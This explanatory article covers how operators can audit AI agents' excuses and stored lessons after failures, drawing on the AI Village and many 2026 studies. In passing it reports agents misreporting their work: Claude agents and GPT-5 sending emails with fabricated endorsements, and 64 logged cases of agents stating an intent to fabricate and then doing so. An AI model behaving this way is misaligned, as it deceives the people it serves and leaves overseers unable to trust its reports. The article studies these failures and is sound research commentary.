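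This is the clearest "contradicted" verdict in the case. The agents named the test before they ran it, the blockade theory and its rival predicted different results, and the agents had the answer within minutes. The commands tested the network only on that afternoon, but that was enough to contradict Gemini's claim that the blockade was still in place.

A week later, staff found the full correction still in Gemini's memory. Gemini was accepting goals from staff again instead of fighting its supposed adversary, but it was no better at reaching those goals. According to the staff's account, "everything is now a bug." The intervention had stopped Gemini from blaming an adversary, but it had gone back to its older false explanation, software bugs.

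An operator who deletes a false lesson could easily make the same discovery. Checking that the correction is still in memory shows only that the agent has kept the text. To find out whether the agent diagnoses failures any better, the operator has to look at its next few excuses.

### When the tools really were at fault

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the latest account, AI Digest's November 2026 profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, which describes more false alarms. Gemini twice reported that all its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread a list of them. It also reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken," then conceded that its testing method was flawed. The profile adds that Gemini's retraction of the adversary theory "didn't hold for long." That doesn't necessarily conflict with what staff found after one week, because the profile covers several more months.

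Gemini was sometimes right about its tools. According to the profile, its difficulties with typing and with the browser were real, although it blamed the tools before checking them. In July, when its goal was to write a serial, its command line was broken, so it pasted its chapters into the chat and Claude Opus 4.8 published them. By mid-October the serial had passed 3,000 chapters. An auditor should therefore check both whether a tool was broken and whether the agent could have reached its goal without it.

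After a year of misclicks, Gemini's own error was a sensible first guess at the cause of any new bug report. But Gemini did not cause the terminal fault in 2025 or the broken command line in 2026, and staff who treated the guess as a conclusion would have left those tools unrepaired.

Gemini doesn't always blame its tools. In the memory shown in the profile, it attributes four failed code submissions to its own "initial overconfidence." In the same entry, it says "a critical GUI failure" (a fault in the graphical interface) forced it to work from the command line. That may be true, since the profile mentions that Gemini's screen went black at some point, but the profile doesn't include a test of the claim.

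### Whether the excuses were lies

Gemini's record in another kind of task is evidence that it isn't generally dishonest. In the autumn of 2025, agents emailed charities and games journalists to promote things they had built. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky found that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims, such as that a charity had adopted a tool it had turned down. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful. She named it the "Most Honest Village Agent So Far," but noted that it wasn't reliable about what counts as a bug.

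Gemini's seven emails are a small sample. In one of the two campaigns, the Claude agents mostly began accurately and started inventing things after five to ten emails, so Gemini may have stopped before it would have done the same. But GPT-5 also sent only seven, and it invented endorsements.

In that article, from November 2025, Tekofsky reported that staff hadn't noticed any agent stating in its reasoning that it would lie and then doing so. They later reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it, for example by reporting a fake web address. That is about 6 in every 10,000 summaries, but it doesn't measure how often agents lie, because most steps give an agent nothing to lie about and false claims often came with no stated intention. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, had both the charity's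 rejection and a claim that the charity had endorsed the tool in the same memory file.

Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed the most suggestive evidence that Gemini's excuses were dishonest. Its displayed reasoning sometimes described a problem as a simple misclick while Gemini kept reporting a bug in chat. If Gemini knew it had misclicked, the bug report would be close to a lie. But they suspect that a smaller model rewrites Gemini's reasoning before it is displayed, partly because some of the text reads like instructions for doing that rewriting. The casual mentions of misclicks may therefore come from the smaller model. Outsiders can't settle the question because the public dataset leaves out the raw model calls. Most of the bug reports seem more likely to have been honest mistakes, because Gemini readily retracted claims when other agents or staff confronted it with evidence.

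### Running the audit properly

All these verdicts were made in hindsight. Nobody wrote down a prediction in advance, except about the network commands, and nobody set rules for which later weeks to compare. Staff and observers wrote about the episodes that struck them, and they probably would not have noticed a dull week in which Gemini correctly reported a broken link. The Village also has only one Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is an old model by current standards. By November 2026 it had been active for more than 2,000 hours with a single continuous memory. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 3 Pro kept going through setbacks without the same despair.

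The tools also changed. Binksmith mentions that staff gave the Gemini agents extra instructions, including one to always look up a button's position before clicking. If misclicks then became rarer, that instruction would be as good an explanation as anything the agent had learned.

An auditor could use the logs to run a much better test. They could randomly sample Gemini's bug reports from the whole period and have a person who hasn't seen the agent's messages judge from the screenshots whether each click landed where it should have. They could then compare the results with other agents' attempts on the same website that week, using only attempts made before the first bug report in the chat.

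Testing the role of memory would take a new experiment. During the shop competition, Gemini recorded repeated interface errors in its notes, and Tekofsky suggests that this led it to expect a bug behind the next misclick. She asks whether a fresh copy would develop the same pattern. Staff could give the same tasks to two copies, one with the old bug entries in its memory and one without. If both blamed the software for their own misclicks, clearing the memory wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

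## False reasons that later behaviour seems to confirm

An agent that blames a tool may stop using it and so collect no evidence that the tool was fine. Suppose the reporting agent stores the lesson "The data service is unreliable on Fridays, so request the figures on Thursday," and follows it for ten weeks. Every report arrives by five, and the agent's behavior fits its excuse. But if the chart caused the original delay, the extra day could have made the reports punctual anyway. If an on-time report is equally likely whether the excuse is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 for each report and for all ten together, so an auditor who began at even odds should stay there.

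The ten weeks show only that the agent acts on its excuse. The right verdict is "not yet tested," because the agent, by following its own lesson, has avoided the conditions that would test the excuse.

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem "self-reinforcing error." In its example, an agent wrongly concludes that a certain request always fails, avoids it from then on, and so never finds out that it works. According to the survey, the harm grows the longer the agent runs, since one wrong lesson can affect thousands of later decisions.

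### The hot stove effect

People and organizations make the same mistake, which Denrell and March (2001) called the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A cat burned by a hot stove may also avoid cold ones and so never learn that most stoves are safe. By contrast, an agent that trusts a bad tool tends to correct its mistake, because it keeps using the tool and sees it fail.

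A false reason can seem confirmed even if the agent only uses the tool less often. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the theory to cases in which a bad experience makes someone try an option less often without abandoning it. Suppose 5% of Friday requests time out, including the agent's first. After 20 more requests, the agent will have recorded about 2 time-outs in 21, or 10%. If it makes only two more, both will probably succeed, and it will have recorded 1 time-out in 3.

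A false lesson that blames a tool can last because the agent obeys it and avoids the tool, so an auditor shouldn't trust a lesson more just because it has lasted.

### The mug and the tomato

*Honest Lying* (Dixit and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed study of false lessons. It analyzes existing logs of a Reflexion agent, which writes a lesson after each failure and reads it before trying again. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now several years old, and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 simulated household tasks.

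In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 lessons it wrote after failing were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the environment repeated the correct instructions before every attempt. While it was working on the tomato, it could learn very little about the mug.

To find such cases, Dixit and colleagues measured how often an agent's lessons repeat themselves. Their Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR) is:

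RRR = lessons that nearly copy an earlier lesson ÷ (all lessons − 1)

Two lessons count as near copies if they score at least 0.85 on a text-similarity scale from 0 to 1. The formula subtracts 1 because the first lesson has nothing to copy. Suppose the reporting agent writes these lessons after four late reports:

1. "The data service is unreliable on Fridays, so request the figures on Thursday."
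2. "The data service is unreliable on Fridays, so get the figures on Thursday."
3. "The chart took too long, so build it only once."
4. "The data service is unreliable on Fridays, so request the figures on Thursday."

The second and fourth lessons are nearly identical to the first, so the RRR is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" if its RRR is at least 0.5.

The agent wrote at least one lesson in 50 of the 134 tasks, and its memory was frozen in 16 of those. None of the 121 lessons from those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle.

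A high RRR doesn't show that a lesson is false. If the data service really delayed the report every week, the agent would be right to write the same lesson every week. When Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, all 142 of its lessons named the right object, but the average RRR was still 0.53, compared with 0.64 for GPT-3.5. Naming the right object is a rough test of accuracy, because a lesson can name the mug and still be wrong about why the attempt failed.

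The paper also reports frozen memory in other kinds of task, including 55 of 67 cases on a simulated shopping site and 4 of 23 programming problems. It attributes the difference to feedback, since the programming agent saw which test had failed, whereas the shopping agent learned only that it had failed. This is plausible, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

The figures for HotpotQA, a set of multi-step research questions, don't belong in this comparison. There, "frozen" means that the agent never answered the question correctly in seven attempts, and the 0.059 listed as its average RRR is the rate at which it corrected wrong answers. The paper also claims that the programming agent corrected itself nearly ten times as often as the HotpotQA agent. That figure seems to come from dividing an RRR of 0.59 by this correction rate, which makes no sense because a higher RRR means more repetition.

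### Whether the false lessons did any harm

To find out whether the lessons caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each trial. The agent solved two tasks in one trial each, compared with seven and eight trials in the original logs. It failed to solve the other 14 within the ten-trial limit. They conclude that memory was harmful in the two tasks it solved and that the other 14 were too hard for the agent.

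The paper's results table casts doubt on this conclusion. It lists how many trials the original agent took to solve each of the 16 tasks. The numbers range from 2 to 14, and twelve are within the ten-trial limit, yet the bottom row gives the agent's score as 0 out of 16. The 16 numbers add up to 121, which is also the number of lessons, as we would expect if the agent wrote one lesson after each failure and then succeeded.

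If the individual entries are right, the agent solved 12 tasks within the limit when it had its bad lessons and only 2 when it had none. Either the memory helped with the other ten, or the reruns differed in some other way, such as by using a newer version of the model. Either way, lack of ability can't fully explain why the agent failed tasks it had solved before.

Dixit and colleagues also tested a fix. A program searched the log for actions that had no effect and actions that the agent kept repeating. The model then wrote its lesson using these findings and the original task, instead of diagnosing its failure freely. The share of lessons that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average RRR fell to 0.10.

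The agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, two of which it could solve without memory. The rise to 86% is weaker evidence for the repair than it appears, because the new prompt included the task description and instructed the model to name the exact objects. The third solved task is better evidence. The agent had been following a route from a different room layout, and once the program flagged the failed action, it looked for another desk lamp and succeeded. On four programming problems, a similar repair left the total unchanged because the agent solved one new problem but failed one it had solved before.

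The study is good evidence that an agent can keep a false lesson through many attempts, but much weaker evidence about how often such lessons cause failures.

### A newer model with the same problem

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found persistent misdiagnosis in a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of its puzzle games, the player unscrews boards by moving screws into a few free holes. Filling the last hole without releasing a board makes the level impossible to finish, but the game shows no message and rejects every further move. A rejected move looks the same as a badly aimed click, so each one seems to confirm that the agent is clicking in the wrong place.

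The researchers started the agent on 24 boards that were already lost. In two thirds of the runs, it blamed its clicks and tried other targets, and only 8 of the 24 runs recovered. When the researchers truthfully told it in one sentence that the board needed recovery, it blamed its clicks in only 3 runs, and 23 recovered. Unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro, which blamed software for its misclicks, this agent blamed itself for clicks that were fine. Admissions of error therefore need testing as much as excuses do.

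Zhang and colleagues then restarted lost levels and let agents try again. Some agents had no memory of the earlier attempt, some had its full history, and some had a summary the agent had written. In all 24 summaries, the agents blamed their execution or a lack of information. They never mentioned that the holes had run out, and in 15 summaries they said to continue the failed attempt.

The retries ended in exactly the same dead end 79% of the time. The summaries were wrong, but deleting them probably wouldn't have helped. Agents with the full history returned to the dead end at least as often as agents with no memory, and no retry in any group solved the level. To learn whether deleting the summaries would help, an auditor has to compare the agent with a copy that has no memory of the failure.

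### Lessons learned from bad luck

Sometimes an agent fails by pure chance and there's nothing to learn. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured what happens when a model has to write a lesson anyway. The October study used 11 current models, served through commercial providers, and 256 invented situations, each with a routine task such as sending invoices and two tools that could do it. The main test had four steps:

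1. A log showed how each tool had performed over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better one had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time, and the worse one 50% to 70%.
2. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, and the tool failed because of a temporary error.
3. A model read this run and wrote a lesson, using the standard instructions of a memory system called ReasoningBank.
4. A new session of the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, then chose a tool for the next run.

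The new sessions given the lesson from the failed run chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, and also 0.4% when the lesson came from an otherwise identical run that had succeeded. All these sessions had the same log, which clearly favored the better tool.

An agent that switched to a worse tool could easily conclude that the lesson was right. If the worse tool works 60% of the time, the next run will probably succeed, and the agent won't see that the better tool would have been safer. The study didn't test this, because no tool actually ran and each session involved only one choice.

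Sensible advice can mislead an agent. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this advice to a new run and started with the worse tool, even though the log showed that this tool had succeeded in only 196 of 365 runs and the better one in 309.

Claude Opus 5.5 handled a similar failure better. It described the single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised staying with the better tool.

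In half of the situations, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events. In that half, the lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 in the other half. The 4-point effect is the better measure of plain error, because without the note a recent failure could be a sign that the tool is currently broken, so switching isn't clearly a mistake.

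The lesson also did almost no harm by itself. When sessions read it after a report that the better tool had just succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki didn't test a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so the advice may matter less than the second reminder of the failure.

### Changing how agents write lessons

ReasoningBank's instructions for failed runs ask the model to work out why the run failed, which presupposes that something needs fixing. Nakayashiki tested two alternatives. One added a note asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew at the time. The other used the same neutral instructions after success and failure, and let the model say that nothing needed to change. The table gives the percentage of sessions that chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance:

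| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson with added note | Lesson from neutral instructions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
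| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of all 11** | **11.6** | **7.5** | **3.1** | **0.4** |

The neutral instructions look like the better default, but neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. Every failure in this study was temporary, so both changes also need testing on tools that have really broken. A model that learns to ignore bad luck might also ignore a real fault.

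*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes another memory system with a similar rule. Its instructions tell the model not to write a failure lesson just because a sound action got an unhelpful response.

Another approach is to review lessons before storing them. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two different models attempted each task twice. A third model compared the four attempts and proposed lessons, and the system stored only those that both of the first two models approved. In a sample of customer-service tasks, 5% of the stored lessons endorsed a mistake the agent had made, compared with 22% when one agent wrote and stored its own lessons. The review rejected 88% of incorrect lessons, but also 18% of correct ones. The review doesn't rerun any task, so a false lesson that looks plausible to both models will get through.

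### Retrying what the agent avoids

An auditor can check an excuse by making the agent, or a copy of it, do what its lesson tells it to avoid. None of these studies tested forced retries for this purpose. For the late report, the auditor has two things to test.

The first is whether the data service is unreliable on Fridays. A small program can send it a test request every Friday and record how long the answer takes. Suppose the excuse implies that half of these requests time out, while the auditor suspects that only 5% do. The probability of three quick answers in a row is 0.95³ = 0.857 if the auditor is right and 0.5³ = 0.125 if the excuse is right. The likelihood ratio is 6.9, which moves even odds to an 87% probability that the auditor is right. If the agent had claimed that the service *always* times out on Fridays, one quick answer would contradict it.

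The second is whether waiting for Friday's figures makes the report late. The operator can't check this with test requests, because the agent has to do the whole job. The operator could have a copy of the agent prepare the report from Friday's figures while the main agent follows its usual routine, so that it does no harm if the copy finishes late. If running a copy is too expensive, the operator could pick one Friday in five at random and tell the agent to request the figures that day. This is slower, since three retries would take about 15 weeks on average.

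The copy shouldn't have the lesson in its memory. An agent that expects the service to fail might give up after a few seconds, and its retry would then seem to confirm the excuse. Comparing copies with and without the lesson also shows whether the lesson affects the agent's work. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison on customer-service tasks where the agent's memory had supplied a lesson known to be false:

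| Lesson | Agent repeated the mistake | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Each row covers 60 runs, on cases the researchers chose because the false lesson came up. Without the lesson, the agent still made the mistake in 30% of runs, so the lesson explains only part of the problem. Correcting the lesson worked better than deleting it, which is a reason to replace a false lesson with the evidence against it.

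The operator should remove only the lesson in question, because the rest of the memory may be useful. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents use tools that have changed without warning. When the documentation left out what a value meant, agents with no experience of the tool completed 63% of tasks, those with up-to-date experience completed all of them, and those with outdated experience completed only 23%.

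A fresh session can also reveal failures that the experienced agent doesn't notice. In one case, a calendar service had renamed its "attendees" field to "guests." The experienced agent kept using the old name, the service accepted the request but ignored the field, and the agent reported success for an event with no participants. An agent without the earlier experience used the new name and created the event correctly.

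Warning the agent that its knowledge may be out of date probably isn't enough. When Xu and colleagues told agents that the service had changed, the success rate rose only from 46% to 50%. Telling agents to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch raised it to 91%, but more than doubled the number of model calls. The reporting agent could similarly check the service's response time each Friday before acting on the lesson.

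Some lessons shouldn't be tested on live systems. If an agent avoids a command because the command once deleted customer records, the operator should test that lesson on a copy of the database or not test it at all.

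## Sound reasons that later behaviour seems to contradict

An auditor can also reject a reason that was right. The agent that blamed its late report on rebuilding the chart promised to build it only once, then rebuilt it six times the next Friday and was late again. It may have been right about the chart and still unable to stop rebuilding it, so the second late report doesn't show that the agent was insincere or that the chart was never the problem.

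Because the agent broke its promise, nobody has tried the fix, so the diagnosis is still "not yet tested." Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for the difference between what a model correctly says it should do and what it does.

### Four models drive a car

In September 2026, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-meter cone course in an empty parking lot. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake. The models could look through the car's cameras, stop the car, or send a command with a direction, a speed, a duration and a short reason. The car kept moving while a model thought, and it braked when a command ran out.

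Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation. After a failed attempt, the operator asked the model why the attempt had ended and what it could do better. The table compares each model's progress along the course with one change it said it would make.

| Model | Progress per attempt | Promised change | What it did in its last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | Move in shorter steps, at about 0.5 to 0.8 meters per second, near bends | Requested only those speeds, after up to 1.5 before, and checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13 |
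| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | Keep the diagonal line of cones on its left | Steered hard left and got past the first corner |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | Send each command before the previous one runs out | Sent every command after the previous one had run out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | Stop using cone colors to decide which side of a line to drive on | Sent two commands to go straight and left the course near the same place |

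Ramabadran and colleagues judged the models' reflections largely accurate, including those of Grok and Sol, the two that didn't improve. An auditor who looked only at progress might wrongly reject their diagnoses.

Grok promised "short overlapping moves" but was probably too slow to make them. In its third attempt, the median gap between its commands was 17.7 seconds, so a move shorter than that would usually end before the next command arrived. It could have requested moves of up to 60 seconds, but the car would have driven farther on an old image. Grok had kept an earlier promise to commit to the first left turn, so it didn't simply ignore its reflections.

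Sol's last attempt is harder to interpret. After its second attempt it wrote, "The decisive error was assuming that cone color identified boundary side," and it began the third by calling the colors irrelevant. It then went straight toward a left turn, which looks like a failure to act on the lesson or to see where the line went. But the car also malfunctioned, reaching 2.8 meters per second when Sol had asked for 1, because its controller had built up too much acceleration while the car was standing still. Nobody knows how far Sol would have got at the requested speed.

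Sticking to a plan doesn't always improve the result. Before its third attempt, Fable planned to steer at 30% by default. It broke that plan at the first corner, where it steered at 100% and got through. It followed the plan at a later right turn, but 30% was too gentle and the safety driver had to brake.

The experiment has only one independent trial per model, since the attempts within a trial share a conversation. The models also ran in different software, and later attempts benefited from what the models had already seen of the course. The results are therefore good examples of how a model's conduct can differ from its promises, but they can't support a ranking of the models by how well they keep promises. A model would also have had some reason to blame its instructions, which gave about 60 seconds as the time for a 90-degree turn at full steering and 1 meter per second. Later measurements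 implied about 25 seconds.

### Correct beliefs and wrong actions

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the knowing-doing gap directly. In this October study, a small model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a simulated grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated three things:

1. **Beliefs.** Activation probes estimated where the model took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers also asked it questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall.
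2. **Values.** They used the model's own moves to infer how much it valued each position, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.
3. **Actions.** They compared each move with the best one available under those beliefs and values.

The belief-action gap is the value lost by choosing the actual move:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

For example, suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model believes it is in cell A and a 20% chance that it believes it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, so it averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. Moving left is worth 1 from either cell. If the model moves left, the gap is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6.

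Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning apparently produced this improvement by helping the model use information it already had. The improvement doesn't seem to come from a clearer picture of the grid, because the probes' estimates of the model's position became less accurate after reasoning.

In three cases the model chose to walk into a wall, although when asked, it correctly said that direction was blocked. The researchers also tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned. In 161 cases its preference changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those cases all six of its answers about its current situation stayed correct.

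These measurements have weaknesses. The inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45% with it, so part of the gap may come from errors in those values. Asking the model a separate question can also bring up a fact that it wasn't using when it moved. Okcu and colleagues state that their measures don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure. If an agent correctly answers "Should you have rebuilt the chart?" in an audit, that doesn't prove it ignored this knowledge on Friday.

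Other studies also find a gap, but its size and causes vary. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* reports that it was the main source of error for every strong system tested. Some systems failed to combine facts they knew, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next subgoal. In one of the settings in *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), every task required an external tool. For one version of Qwen3-235B, the share of cases in which the model recognized this but didn't use the tool correctly was 43 percentage points higher than the share in which it used the tool correctly without recognizing the need. The difference was only 2 points for a version that reasons first.

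A small gap between a model's reasoning and its decisions isn't always a good sign. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the correct next step appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final decision. The model with the lowest rate committed to an action more readily, but often chose the wrong one.

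### The right diagnosis and the wrong response

An agent may also diagnose a problem correctly but respond to it badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and explain each week's order. The models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, such as a congested port, typically within a week, but two of the four scored worse on average than a simple ordering rule that ignored every warning sign.

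In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognized that the port was congested but stopped ordering because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the same congestion, and the model ended the run with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when a canal closed for two weeks. It bought so much extra stock and protection that it was still paying for them after the canal reopened.

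During long disruptions, the models ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the difficult weeks they had diagnosed correctly, which an auditor could easily misread as a failure to act. Across all the runs, every model ran out more often in difficult weeks it had diagnosed than in those it had missed (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), probably because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice. The reporting agent might likewise notice its chart problem mainly in busy weeks, when it is most likely to be late whatever it does.

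Deb and Krishnan's simulator fixed all outside events in advance, so they could check whether a better response was possible. They ran a reference program through the same 26 weeks. It had the same weekly observations as the models, plus the exact probabilities behind the simulation. An operator can make a rougher check by giving another agent the same data, deadline and chart. If that agent also files late, the first agent's broken promise may not have caused the delay.

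### How often similar failures return

Repeated failure is common even when an agent writes down lessons. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) followed an agent through 500 financial reasoning tasks. The agent failed 142 of them, and 115 of those failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure. Seventy-three resembled at least five later failures, and 17 resembled at least twenty.

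"Resembled" means that a program gave the written descriptions and diagnoses of two failures a similarity score above 0.8. Failures with different causes can have similar descriptions, particularly when all the tasks are of one kind. The 81% is therefore evidence that similar-looking errors keep returning, but it doesn't measure how often the agent broke promises.

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, compared agents with people in August 2026 on three games: Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and one in which the player builds walls to trap a cat. Each has a tempting but poor strategy, such as flipping as many discs as possible in Othello. The analysis covered 32 people, who each played at least 11 games, and four agent designs that learn from experience, which each played 128 games.

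Most people improved steadily. All 12 Four in a Row players, for example, chose the best column more often by the end. The agents sometimes improved for a while and then got worse again. Guo and colleagues read the agents' logs and found problems at four levels:

- The agent miscalculated what a move would do to the board.
- It misjudged which position would be better later on.
- It stored a sound principle, such as checking for threats, but didn't turn it into a step it carried out before every move.
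- It kept making similar errors despite a growing store of lessons.

The third problem is the closest to the broken promise about the chart. "Build the chart once" gives the agent a goal but no stopping point. A more usable lesson might be "After the first chart, check the time and upload the report." The four levels come from a qualitative reading of the logs, so they are better used as a checklist than as a measure of how common each problem is.

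Some repetition may have an even simpler cause, which is that language models tend to copy text already in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that agents built on small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and links this to that tendency.

### How much a repeated failure should count

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed agents the log of an earlier failure, sometimes followed by up to nine logs without that kind of failure, then put them in a situation just before the same kind of mistake could happen. Agents avoided single-step mistakes 48.5% of the time if the model had diagnosed the earlier failure correctly, and 37.3% of the time otherwise.

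A correct diagnosis helped, but agents still repeated the mistake in 51.5% of those cases, compared with 62.7% of the others. The likelihood ratio for one repeated mistake is therefore:

0.627 ÷ 0.515 = 1.22

If the diagnosis seemed equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, one repeat raises the probability that it was wrong from 50% to only 55%. Reaching 87% would take about ten independent repeats.

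These rates shouldn't be applied directly to a current agent. The models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, are from 2025, and the researchers tested the models' diagnoses separately from the lessons the agents stored. The comparison group also includes partly correct diagnoses. But the calculation shows why a repeated mistake is weak evidence when agents often repeat mistakes they understand.

Success after a lesson can be just as misleading. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 185 tasks it had previously failed. Retrying without a stored lesson, it solved 42 at the first new encounter, 22 of those again at the second, and 18 at all three. With lessons trained into small additions to the model's weights, the corresponding numbers were 52, 40 and 35. If the reporting agent files one report on time, as it promised, the next late report may only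 mean that the first success was lucky.

### Telling the explanations apart

When later behaviour contradicts an agent's stated reason, an auditor has at least six explanations to consider. The table applies them to the agent that promised to build its chart only once.

| Explanation | Further test | What behavior alone can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Inability:** the agent can't carry out the fix | Let the software enforce the fix by blocking a second chart, and see whether the report arrives on time | Whether the agent tried and failed or never tried |
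| **Lost memory:** the agent didn't have the lesson when it needed it | Check the log for the lesson, then repeat the episode with the lesson placed just before the chart step | Whether the agent ignored the lesson or never read it |
| **Changed conditions:** the fix no longer suits the task | Compare the two weeks' workload, tools and instructions, then rerun the later task under the old conditions | Whether the fix would have worked the first time |
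| **Chance:** the agent usually succeeds with the fix but failed this time | Repeat the later episode several times from the same starting point, with and without the lesson | Whether one late report is bad luck or part of a pattern |
| **Rationalisation:** the stated reason was plausible but not the cause | Remove the blamed cause, leave the rival causes in place, and see whether the failures continue at the same rate | Whether the agent believed its reason |
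| **Deliberate deceit:** the agent knew of a different account and hid it | Look for that account in notes or messages written before the excuse, then vary whether the agent expects anyone to check | Whether the agent meant to mislead |

More than one of these reasons can apply. The log is the easiest place to start, as it may show that the lesson was missing or that the task had changed. In *BenchTrace*, agents playing text adventure games usually became less likely to avoid a known mistake as more logs came between the lesson and the test. Lessons also transferred badly to new settings. In those games, agents that had learned from a failure in a different game scored below an agent with no such experience, because they applied the old advice too rigidly.

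A lesson can also be in memory but hard to use. Nguyen and colleagues let another agent add lessons without deleting any. Its accuracy on new tasks peaked at 57% after 150 training steps and fell to 7% after 1,000, when its memory held 919 entries. Most of its final outputs contained no answer that the grading program could extract. Finding the right lesson in memory therefore doesn't rule out a memory problem.

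Repeating the lesson just before the decision is a better test, and the grid study gives some reason to think it could work. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence recommending the model's second choice, the model switched to it whenever it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move. Even when it had been at least 95% sure, it switched 62.5% of the time. If a reminder at the chart step makes the reporting agent stop after one chart, the agent was able to carry out the fix all along. If the reminder changes nothing, the operator can have the software block the second chart.

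Blocking the second chart helps to separate inability from rationalisation. If the report is late as often as before, repeated charts probably weren't the cause. If it arrives on time, the diagnosis is more plausible, although saving the same amount of time elsewhere might have been enough. A similar test for Grok would be to stop the car while the model thinks. If Grok then got past the first corner, slowness would be a good explanation for its broken promise.

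Sometimes the lesson an agent stores repeats its mistaken diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a task that forbids using travel certificates to pay for a reservation change. The system rejects the payment, and the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. If it follows this advice and fails again, the failure does count against its diagnosis, because the agent did what it said it would do.

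The auditor should consider deceit last, because it requires evidence that the other five explanations don't. It would be relevant if the agent had written that the data service caused the delay before it blamed the chart. The agent may still have changed its mind between the two statements, so the auditor needs to check whether it learned anything new. Six more charts on the next Friday wouldn't strengthen the case for deceit, since an agent that couldn't stop rebuilding the chart would have done the same.
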